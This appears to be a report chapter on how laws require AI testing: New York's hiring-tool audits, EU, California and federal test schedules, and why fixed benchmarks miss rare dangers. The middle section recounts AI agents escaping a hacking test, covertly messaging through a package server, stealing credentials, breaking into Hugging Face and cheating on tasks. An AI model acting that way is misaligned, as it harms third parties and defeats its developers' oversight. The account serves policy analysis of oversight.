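The audit does not examine whether the tool can identify people who will do the job well. Software that picked applicants at random would be useless to the employer, but its impact ratios would be close to 1 if enough people applied. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* describes how American federal guidelines of 1978, written for paper-and-pencil tests, addressed differences between groups and also set out what kind of study shows that a test predicts job performance. New York's audit also does not have to cover age or disability, and an auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

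An auditor can use test data when an employer has too few real applicants for a meaningful calculation. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16 per cent of audit reports did so, and that some auditors had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Ratios calculated from such scores don't measure how the tool treats real people. Another 75 per cent used historical data, which may combine data from applicants to several employers that use the same software. An employer can therefore publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

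Applicants often don't state their race or sex, and leaving them out can change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and the auditor leaves out 20 applicants of unknown sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the rate for women would be 36 out of 120, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If they were all women whom it selected, the ratio would be about 1.17. When Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits like these for the published audits, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They recognise that the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group, and when they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

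### How many employers published an audit

Few employers appear to have published an audit in the law's first months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers between 24 October and 9 November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. After checking the findings and asking employers for corrections, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

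The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use automated tools, and others may have decided that the law does not cover the tools they use. It covers a tool only if the tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a conclusion reached in another way. Two employers could use the same software and have different duties because one gives the software's score slightly more weight. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or did not need one.

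The published results may also be better than the unpublished ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in *Null Compliance* were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, auditors estimated that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer that publishes a poor ratio may be giving evidence to someone who wants to sue it. A discrimination case can cost much more than the city's fine for withholding the audit, which is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

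Gerchick and colleagues later searched for more than a year and found a larger set of 116 audits, in 44 reports, from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the small number in *Null Compliance*, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted here if any one of them is below 0.8. The team found audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies.

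The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches. The staff also called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department.

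The sample of 32 probably understates the problem, because researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified these companies as having published audits. The sample therefore excludes employers that should have published one and did not. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and said it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to create a process for finding breaches without waiting for a complaint. Timko and Schmidt work for a company that sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

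WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, under a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. The law firm expects more investigations and advises companies to list the automated tools they use in employment decisions.

### The case for fixed tests

Fixed tests are cheaper than most other evaluations. One person spending a minute per answer could mark China's sample of 1,000 in about 17 hours, and software can mark another thousand much faster. A New York auditor needs little more than the number of applicants in each group and the tool's decisions or scores. Eticas, an auditing company, reports in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) that its software does the required audit for a fraction of the cost of a manual one.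 Eticas sells the software, but the calculation is simple enough to make the claim plausible. A human uplift study, by contrast, requires testers to recruit people and observe them at work.

A common method also lets people compare results. Because the auditors in New York all had to report impact ratios, Gerchick and colleagues could combine audits from 11 firms in one dataset and look for patterns. The comparison was imperfect, partly because the auditors disagreed over which group to use as the benchmark. In 54 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Scores under the Chinese standard are harder to compare because each developer writes its own questions. If one model gives 95 per cent safe answers and another gives 92 per cent, the first may be safer or may have had an easier test.

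The strongest argument for fixed tests is that an official can enforce them without relying on the company's view of what is adequate. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* warns that when a law requires "accuracy" or "fairness" without a detailed specification, companies end up writing the standard they are judged by. Its example is the Dutch tax authority, which used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. No published standard set an error rate above which the authority had to stop and correct the system.

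Even a crude limit on the rate of false accusations might have given an outsider clear grounds to intervene, although meeting it would not have shown that the system was fair. China's pass marks give officials such grounds, because a model that refuses only 93 per cent of the questions it should refuse falls below the pass mark. New York's Local Law 144 lets officials fine an employer for failing to publish its impact ratios, but it provides no penalty for a ratio as low as 0.3.

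## When must tests be run, and what happens in between?

Most mandated tests of frontier models are due just before release. The EU's Code of Practice also requires tests during development, after important changes and, for the most capable released models, about every six months. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but it sets no dates for the tests. A company can therefore use a model internally for months without a full assessment. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible for a break-in at another company, Hugging Face.

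### Four triggers

Release is the easiest trigger for testing to enforce because anyone can check the date. It is also the last point at which a developer can keep a dangerous model from the public. This matters most if the developer publishes the weights, since it cannot take them back. But a test at release comes too late to prevent harm inside the company, and a change to the model the next day can make the results out of date.

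A rule can also require tests at fixed intervals. These tests are due whether or not anything important has happened, so a developer cannot avoid one by calling a change minor. They can also pick up changes outside the model, such as a new jailbreak. The drawback is that a danger can go unnoticed between tests. If a model becomes dangerous at a random moment and its developer tests it every six months, the next test is three months away on average.

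Developers run other tests after a measurable change. A developer might run a short hacking test each time it doubles the computing power used for training, so growth from 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ operations would require three tests. A finished model can also become more dangerous without further training if it gets new tools or more computing power when it is used. If a model succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts to break into a server, someone who can pay for 50 independent attempts has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

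An incident can show that an earlier assessment was wrong. Testing after incidents wastes little effort, but by then the model may already have harmed someone. A rule that requires such testing is more useful if near misses count as incidents and the company recognises them.

### The EU code's schedule

The EU code uses all four triggers. During development, developers must run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated question sets, at trigger points. Samwald and colleagues suggest defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, computing power in use or new tools. The developer chooses the points and justifies them in its framework. These short tests don't have to meet the code's standards for rigour or involve outside evaluators. A worrying result should lead to a broader assessment.

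The developer must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market. The code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable time for most evaluations, including design, debugging and analysis. The developer should send its report to the AI Office by the release date. The report can arrive up to 15 business days later if the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer immediately sends an interim report justifying the release. People could therefore be using the model for three weeks before officials see the detailed results.

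After release, the developer must reassess the model and update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Possible grounds include further training, new tools, more computing power used to run the model, better evaluation methods, and a serious incident or near miss involving the same model or a similar one. If the developer is deliberately changing a released model, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. In other cases, it must finish within "a reasonable amount of time".

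Developers must also update the reports on their most capable released models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and tools have not changed since the last report, or if they will release a more capable model in less than a month. They can also skip it if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk they have identified.

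If the reference model later no longer counts as safe, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped, such as testing by outside evaluators. Suppose researchers show in March that a reference model can help people make a dangerous virus. A similar model that relied on the comparison could stay on sale until September without outside testing, unless the discovery also undermined the developer's case for that model and so required an earlier update.

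The small gains the exemption allows could also accumulate if each new model became the reference for the next. The code limits this by requiring any reference model released after the code's publication to have completed the full assessment itself. It does not specify whether a model that skipped outside testing under the exemption qualifies as a reference.

Serious incidents have much shorter deadlines. A developer must file its first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights.

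### California's summaries and the federal window

In California, a large developer must also produce a release report for a "substantially modified" version of an old model, and its own framework describes how it decides what counts as substantial. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, these are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. How often a developer must make such assessments depends on its framework, and one that made none during the quarter would have nothing to summarise.

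An earlier version of the bill would have made assessments of internal use public, but lawmakers replaced that requirement with the confidential summaries, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

The federal scheme asks developers for access to a model for up to 30 days. This period comes before the model's release to "trusted partners", the organisations that get it early, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to Just Security. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 business days, which would be just enough for one round of evaluations at the EU code's pace if government testers got the full period.

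The administration had still not published its framework by 13 October 2026, and Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered. The scheme may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's actions since April together amount to a licensing system.

### One model under three schedules

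A hypothetical company has signed the EU code, counts as a large developer in California and takes part in the federal scheme. In January it finishes training a model and lets 300 engineers use it to write code. In March it gives the model access to company servers so that it can work overnight. In May it runs its pre-release tests, and in June it releases the model. In September it adds tools that let the model control a customer's web browser and make payments.

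| Event | EU code | California | Federal scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: internal use begins | Short tests, if the company has set a trigger here | Summary of any internal-risk assessment, normally within three months | Nothing |
| March: access to company servers | Short tests, if the company treats new tools as a trigger | Included in the next summary, if the company has assessed it | Nothing |
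| May: testing for release | Full assessment, normally with outside evaluators | The assessment that the company's framework promises | Government access for up to 30 days |
| June: release | Full report to the AI Office, up to 15 business days late | Public summary of the results | Nothing further |
| September: browser and payment tools | New assessment before customers get the tools, if they undermine the case for accepting the risks | New public summary, if the company considers the change substantial | Unclear |

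The EU code handles the September change best, because the company has to assess the new tools before customers can use them. In California, the company could add the tools without a new report if its framework treated such changes as minor.

All three schedules are weak between January and April. Suppose the model uses an engineer's password in April to open files it isn't allowed to read. The company's short tests might miss this tendency, and the California summary might mention only an assessment done before the model had access to the servers. The full assessment in May could reveal the problem, but by then the model would have worked overnight on company servers for about two months.

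### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) called it "the first significant autonomous AI hack". An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, but GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's flagship models, also took part. OpenAI (2026) initially called the research model "pre-release", but said a week later that the model was a prototype it had never intended to release. The distinction matters because many legal duties depend on release.

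The problem began during training. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that required online files, but it had no internet access. It tried to get online through Artifactory, a server that supplied agents with software packages, and failed. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the server asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart could now exchange messages. By 26 May, some had reached the internet through the server. An internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time.

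On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator access to the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff who responded traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using the server as a message board. They advised that the test did not need to stop. Heavy use by the agents brought the server down on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. The leaders handling the incident did not realise how significant the message board was, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

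In ExploitGym, an agent must break into software and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI was running the test without the safeguards on its public products, to measure the models' full ability. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these 198 tasks accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents that used a very large amount of reasoning were the main drivers.

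By 8 July, agents had rebuilt the message board and regained internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. On 10 July, one agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online and shared them with the others. Over the next three days, agents combined stolen credentials with previously unknown security flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

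Most of the agents had already found the hidden text by cheating. They continued because they thought the text alone would not be enough, since the published scoring rules also required them to use the intended software flaw. OpenAI's version of the test did not check whether they had used that flaw, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI linked the two events on 20 July and announced its models' involvement the next day.

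OpenAI had a system that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour, but was not using it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the system knowing what had happened. It now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests models with tools, if they are at least as capable as Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

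Much of this account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in how the incident looked. But the security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's main findings, METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour, and Hugging Face released its own report. Fortune reported on 29 July that security researchers and executives were putting heavy pressure on OpenAI to share more. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August.

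### Which legal test was due?

No law clearly required a test of the research model before the break-in. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which METR quotes in its comparison of the laws, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A prototype that stays off the market never reaches the deadline for a full assessment. The EU code covers development before release, so someone could argue that short tests were due. But the code relies on the Act's definitions, and even if it applied to the prototype, OpenAI would have chosen which points triggered the tests.

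For Sol, by contrast, OpenAI would have had to complete a full assessment before putting it on the European market, and Sol's part in the break-in could be grounds for a new one. If the break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had to send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that Sol was involved. However, the report and any new assessment would come after the incident. The Commission also could not enforce these duties until 2 August, when the unit responsible had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

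California's release report was not due, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. A developer's framework must explain how the developer reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", but the law does not define "extensively", and running a prototype through tests may not qualify. The quarterly summaries were unlikely to help either. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, and OpenAI's alert came 11 days later. With summaries due about every 91 days, a deadline had roughly a one in eight chance of falling in that period. Even if one had, the state would have received only a summary of an assessment, which might not have mentioned the events of May and June.

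OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in to California afterwards. Three of the four types of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents got round its controls, but it is less clear whether they did so by deceiving OpenAI.

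The federal scheme did not apply because OpenAI had no plans to release the model and the administration did not finalise its framework until August. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 23 July, cites the break-in as an example of the danger. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's reporting duty covers only events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", which would seem to exclude the break-in.

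An earlier capability test might not have prevented the break-in, since the agents escaped during one. OpenAI needed to check whether its test environment could contain these agents, and to watch them while the test ran. Agents had already reached the internet in May and taken control of the server in June, which was evidence that the environment was inadequate. A rule requiring a pause and a review after a near miss could have applied both times. Under the EU code, a near miss may be grounds for updating a model's report or reviewing the developer's framework, but the code does not specifically require developers to stop a test.

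OpenAI's models broke into real systems during tests in 2026, and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that voluntary reports from companies had proved insufficient. Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate and "greater visibility into internal deployments".

### Are fixed intervals worth the paperwork?

A developer could object that tests at fixed intervals mostly produce redundant paperwork. If neither the model nor its uses have changed, a second assessment should give much the same result as the first. If each round takes 20 business days, two rounds a year would take up about a sixth of an evaluation team's working time, which it could otherwise spend on a new and possibly more dangerous model. A small unit of officials reading the reports could also miss an important one among many routine updates.

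The EU code already addresses much of this objection. It exempts unchanged models from the six-monthly update, and a developer reassessing a model can reuse any part of the earlier assessment that is still appropriate. The remaining work is mainly on models that have changed.

For those models, the interval is useful because the developer decides whether a change is important enough to require an earlier assessment. The developer has a reason to call a change minor if a full assessment would delay a product. It might also be right about each change but wrong about their combined effect. Suppose a company makes five small updates in six months, and each raises the model's success rate on a hacking test by three percentage points, from 20 per cent to 35 per cent in total. An assessment at six months would compare the model with the version in the last report and show the whole increase.

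A six-month interval is far too long to stop an incident like OpenAI's, in which agents regained internet access and were running code on Hugging Face's servers within three days. To stop one, developers need continuous monitoring and clear rules on when to halt. The EU code's six-monthly updates also apply only to models on the market, so even weekly updates would not have covered OpenAI's research model. Internal models need tests triggered by events other than release, such as the first time a company gives a model access to its servers or runs it with its safeguards removed.

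## Why do required tests leave out the most informative ones?

A test is informative if its result should change what people believe about a model or what they do with it. Legal requirements favour tests that developers can run the same way every time and that acceptable models will reliably pass. The results of these tests often change beliefs very little. The most informative tests tend to be exploratory, built for one model and open to dispute. The EU's Code of Practice does require some open-ended testing, but officials can more easily check whether a developer made an effort than whether it searched well.

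### How far a result should change a belief

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous, and its developer can run one of two tests. Safe models pass test A 99 per cent of the time, and dangerous models 90 per cent. Safe models pass test B 90 per cent of the time, and dangerous models 30 per cent. The table shows the expected results if 1,000 such models, 100 of them dangerous, took each test.

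| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass | 891 | 810 |
| Safe models that fail (false alarms) | 9 | 90 |
| Dangerous models that pass | 90 | 30 |
| Dangerous models that fail | 10 | 70 |
| Chance of danger after a pass | 9.2% | 3.6% |
| Chance of danger after a fail | 53% | 44% |
| Expected information | 0.016 bits | 0.124 bits |

The chance of danger after a pass comes from Bayes' rule, which here means dividing the dangerous models that pass by all the models that pass:

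Test A: (0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 0.090 ÷ 0.981 ≈ 9.2%

Test B: (0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.030 ÷ 0.840 ≈ 3.6%

If the developer releases models only when the chance of danger is below 5 per cent, test A is a waste of time, because the developer would have to withhold the model whether it passed or failed. A pass on test B would allow a release.

The last row of the table combines passes and fails in one number. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, in bits, is H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the answer is yes. It is zero when the answer is certain and 1 bit when the chances are even. At 10 per cent it is 0.469 bits. The expected information from a test is the average amount by which its result reduces that uncertainty:

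Test A: 0.469 − [0.981 × H(0.092) + 0.019 × H(0.526)] ≈ 0.016 bits

Test B: 0.469 − [0.840 × H(0.036) + 0.160 × H(0.438)] ≈ 0.124 bits

Test B removes about a quarter of the uncertainty, and test A about 3 per cent.

Test B also causes ten times as many false alarms. Compared with test A, it stops 60 more dangerous models and 81 more safe ones. If a fail always blocks release, test B is the better choice when releasing one dangerous model does more harm than 1.35 needless delays (81 ÷ 60). Most people would accept that many delays to stop a model that could help someone make a nerve agent. The developer might not, because it pays for the delays while most of the harm would fall on others.

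In theory, passing 12 independent versions of test A is about as informative as passing test B once, but about 11 per cent of safe models would fail at least one version, so false alarms become a problem again. In practice, versions of one test are rarely independent. A dangerous model that passes one version because the test does not cover its particular danger, or because the model recognises the test, may well pass all 12.

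The same reasoning applies to red-teaming. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a team's failure to break a model can be weak evidence of safety even if the team breaks most unsafe models. In one of Kaur's invented examples, the team breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models but also 85 per cent of safe ones, so surviving the test lowers a model's odds of being unsafe by only a third. If the team broke just 10 per cent of safe models, surviving would lower those odds to a ninth of their original value. To measure how often they break unsafe models, testers need a reference model that they know has the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

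### Why the law favours test A

A company needs to know its duties before a regulator can fairly punish it for neglecting them, so someone has to write a required test before seeing the model. A good red-teamer chooses tests in response to what the model does. Suppose a tester notices that a model repairing a database has begun to read employees' emails. She asks for its written reasoning, invents three new tasks involving email and finds that the model is looking for passwords. No statute could have listed those tasks in advance, and another tester might never have thought of them, or might have read the same reasoning and concluded that the model was looking for the database's manual. She also needed to see the model's reasoning, which the developer may regard as a trade secret.

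Regulators also want to treat companies alike, which is difficult if each model gets a different test. The EU faces this problem with its regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI systems under official supervision before selling them. Every member state must have at least one by August 2027. Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, argue that each system needs its own metrics, thresholds and methods, which "cannot be prescribed in advance". But the AI Act requires the AI Office to collect findings from all the sandboxes, which assumes that officials can compare them. Buscemi and colleagues built software that lets each sandbox choose its own tests and stores the results in a common format. This makes it easier to put results side by side, but a score of 90 per cent may still mean something quite different on one test than on another.

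Test A is easier to defend in court because a model that fails it is more likely than not to be dangerous. By contrast, 56 per cent of the models that fail test B are safe, and a company whose model failed could truthfully tell a judge so. The regulator could avoid this problem by treating a fail as a reason for further testing, but a simple pass mark does not allow that. A legal test must also be possible to pass, or it amounts to a ban on the product. Because one in ten safe models fails test B, developers would press for a lower pass mark, which would also let more dangerous models through.

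EU regulators must also respect proportionality, a legal principle that limits the burdens they can impose. *New paper in Science* (2026), from the European Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, describes how staff of the centre and the AI Office, writing in a personal capacity, applied the principle to AI evaluations. An evaluation should provide enough information about a specific risk, no less burdensome evaluation should provide about the same information, and the information should be worth the burden. These criteria do not always favour less burdensome tests. Test A might provide too little information to meet the first criterion, and it could not replace test B under the second because it reveals so much less. However, a regulator has to estimate a test's value before requiring it, which is easier for a test with a long record than for a search that may find nothing.

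Required tests also concentrate on dangers that someone has already described, but people often discover a model's unexpected abilities and tendencies only after its release, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes. Even when a danger is well known, the most informative test may be unethical, such as letting an amateur try to build a bioweapon with a model's help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen as an example of a substitute. A high score shows that the model knows the subject, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could guide a beginner through months of laboratory work.

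To require test B, a regulator would also need to know which models should fail it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major regulatory framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or specifies how to verify that a system meets the definition.

Fixed tests can still be very informative about common failures. Suppose a model fails on either 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent of requests. By Kaur's calculations, 520 questions without a failure divide the odds of the higher rate by about 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the same result cuts the odds by less than a quarter. A standard question set may therefore be large enough to test for rude or biased answers but far too small to test for the rare, catastrophic failures that concern the lawmakers behind frontier laws.

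### What the familiar benchmarks cover

A lawmaker who wants a ready-made fixed test might start with the public benchmarks that companies already report. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how much these would reveal about the risks in the EU code. It covered five benchmarks chosen from public documents by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, plus a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions. About nine in ten come from MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and BBQ, which tests for social bias.

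An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified every question by which of the code's capabilities and propensities it tested. A question could count towards more than one category. The researchers used a list of 13 capabilities and nine propensities, one fewer of each than in the final code. To check the method, experts classified 597 of the questions. The model's agreement with them, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement.

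| What the questions test | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Ability to reason about itself | 11 |
| Ability to operate autonomously | 5 |
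| Ability to evade human oversight | 0 |
| Ability to copy or improve itself | 0 |
| Ability to automate AI research | 0 |
| Tendency to collude with other AI systems | 0 |

Even the large numbers overstate how much is tested. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, and they count because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement, even if the model just lacked the relevant information. Prandi and colleagues also estimate that 88 per cent of all the questions relate to harmful manipulation, but nearly all of these test for hallucination or bias. Only 0.3 per cent test whether a model can manipulate anyone.

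The zeros apply only to these six benchmarks. The researchers' survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used SecureBio, a biosecurity benchmark outside the six. The researchers also acknowledge that companies commission specialised tests from outside groups such as METR, often confidentially. Developers may therefore still test for loss of control or weapons. But the results show that a law requiring only the most familiar benchmarks would have produced a lot of evidence about factual errors and almost none about the dangers that frontier laws address.

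More specialised public tests exist. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, describes benchmarks for hacking as quite mature and those for manipulation as at an early stage. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. The items cover all four risks that developers must always assess under the EU code, though the paper describes the coverage as still uneven. A lawmaker in 2026 would nonetheless have far more suitable material than the six benchmarks in the earlier study.

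### Can a benchmark work like a crash test?

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that no existing benchmark can do for AI what a crash test does for a car. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand one at 60, because engineers understand how speed and construction affect the outcome. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a model answers as it does. A model may refuse to explain how to smuggle drugs, then explain it when the user capitalises a few letters. On this view, a pass guarantees nothing about even slightly different requests, and a regulator who relies on it will approve unsafe systems. Manufacturers have found ways round crash tests too, but engineers do understand car crashes better than anyone understands a model's answers.

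A model's safety score can depend on how the test requests are formatted. Stanovsky and colleagues gave 11 models 160 harmful requests, each in 20 formats, and had another AI model judge the 35,200 answers. Most of the models scored at least five percentage points higher for safety in their best format than in their worst. For Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, the gap was 20 points.

A gap this large shows that a score from a single format is imprecise, which is a good reason to test many formats and report the range. The score is still informative, because a model that refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests in one format and 90 per cent in another is very different from one that refuses half. The 11 models were also small, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and much weaker than the frontier models of 2026.

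Emmerson and colleagues' results for newer models partly support the argument. When they rephrased the questions or asked the model to reconsider its answer, no model's average score moved by more than 3.5 points out of 100. Scores changed more when they placed the same requests in simulated workplaces, with background documents and pressure to complete a task. On the original questions, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Flash scored 81 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80 (higher is safer). In the simulated workplaces, Qwen fell to 64 and Sol rose to 88. A regulator would have learned almost nothing from the original scores about which model was safer for office work.

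Averages can also hide serious failures. When Emmerson and colleagues counted only the model's worst answer to each altered request, scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Part of this drop is inevitable, because the worst of several answers cannot be better than their average. A human reviewer also judged that about one in six of the altered requests sampled no longer tested the same harm. The worst answer still matters, because an attacker needs only one wording that works.

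Crash tests may also be too high a standard. Kaur compares AI evaluations to drug trials, which support stronger or weaker claims depending on their size and design. Regulators can approve a drug based on trials without fully understanding how the drug works. But the trial patients need to resemble the people who will take the drug, and AI benchmark questions often don't resemble what users ask. Kaur compared questions from two popular safety benchmarks with about 9,000 real user queries and found the benchmark questions more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmark questions may be closer to what attackers type.

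The argument in *Beyond Benchmarks* also applies only when a model passes a test. One of the models in the experiment gave advice on smuggling cocaine, and a regulator can act on that failure without knowing why it happened.

Stanovsky and colleagues would replace benchmarks with human oversight in high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, backed by audits of real results. Lower-risk products would carry warnings. This could suit a hospital where a doctor has time to check each diagnosis, but it offers little protection against a general-purpose model that helps a stranger plan an attack. No expert is watching the conversation, and an audit may find the problem only after the attack has happened. Developers therefore have to test for such dangers before release, and the weaknesses of benchmarks are a reason to add tests that probe more deeply.

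### Can the law require open-ended testing?

The EU code already requires open-ended testing. Samwald and colleagues state that a developer's evaluations must include it "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Emergent properties are abilities or behaviours that a model develops without being deliberately trained to have them. The clause directly addresses the complaint that legal tests only look for known dangers. The American state laws have no equivalent and leave the matter to each developer's framework.

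Enforcing the clause is harder, because it sets no minimum number of hours, testers or methods. Suppose one company gives five specialists a month with a version of the model that has no safeguards, and another asks an engineer to chat with the finished product for an afternoon. Both could report that they had done open-ended testing.

The AI Office would have good grounds to reject the second company's report. According to *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), no standards for the quality of such evaluations existed in late 2024. The code now sets some for testers' expertise, access and time, and they also apply to open-ended testing. The company must also provide more random samples than its report contains if the office asks, and hand over any record of the model's actions that materially affects the understanding of a risk. An official who read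 the engineer's transcripts could soon see how little the engineer had tried.

A serious search that found nothing is much harder to judge. If five specialists find no flaws in a month, the model may be safe, or they may have looked in the wrong places. An official could learn more by testing the same team on models with known hidden flaws, in line with Kaur's advice on reference models. If the team found the flaw nine times in ten and raised a false alarm on one sound model in ten, a clean result would lower the chance that the model under test is dangerous from 10 per cent to 1.2 per cent. The code does not specifically require such a check.

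The code also expects evaluations to be reproducible, which is difficult when each team searches for flaws by following its own leads. Other teams can reproduce a flaw more easily than the search that found it. The first person to ask for bomb-making instructions in Morse code needed an unusual idea, but anyone can now repeat the request. Regulators can then add it to a fixed test, although by then the developer has probably corrected the flaw.

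A company could also dispute whether the clause binds it. The code is voluntary, and any fine would have to be based on the AI Act itself. Article 55 requires "standardised protocols", and a developer might argue that a free-form search is not one. The Commission could answer that the article also requires adversarial testing to identify systemic risks, which no fixed list of questions can do completely. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the code for giving too little guidance on how to turn its requirements into working risk management, so companies and officials have plenty of room to disagree.

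The clause may even reward a weak search. A company that looks hard will probably find more problems, which it must report, and it must then show that the remaining risk is acceptable before release, while one that barely looks can submit a short, reassuring report. The AI Office can correct this only by treating a careless search as a breach, even when nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

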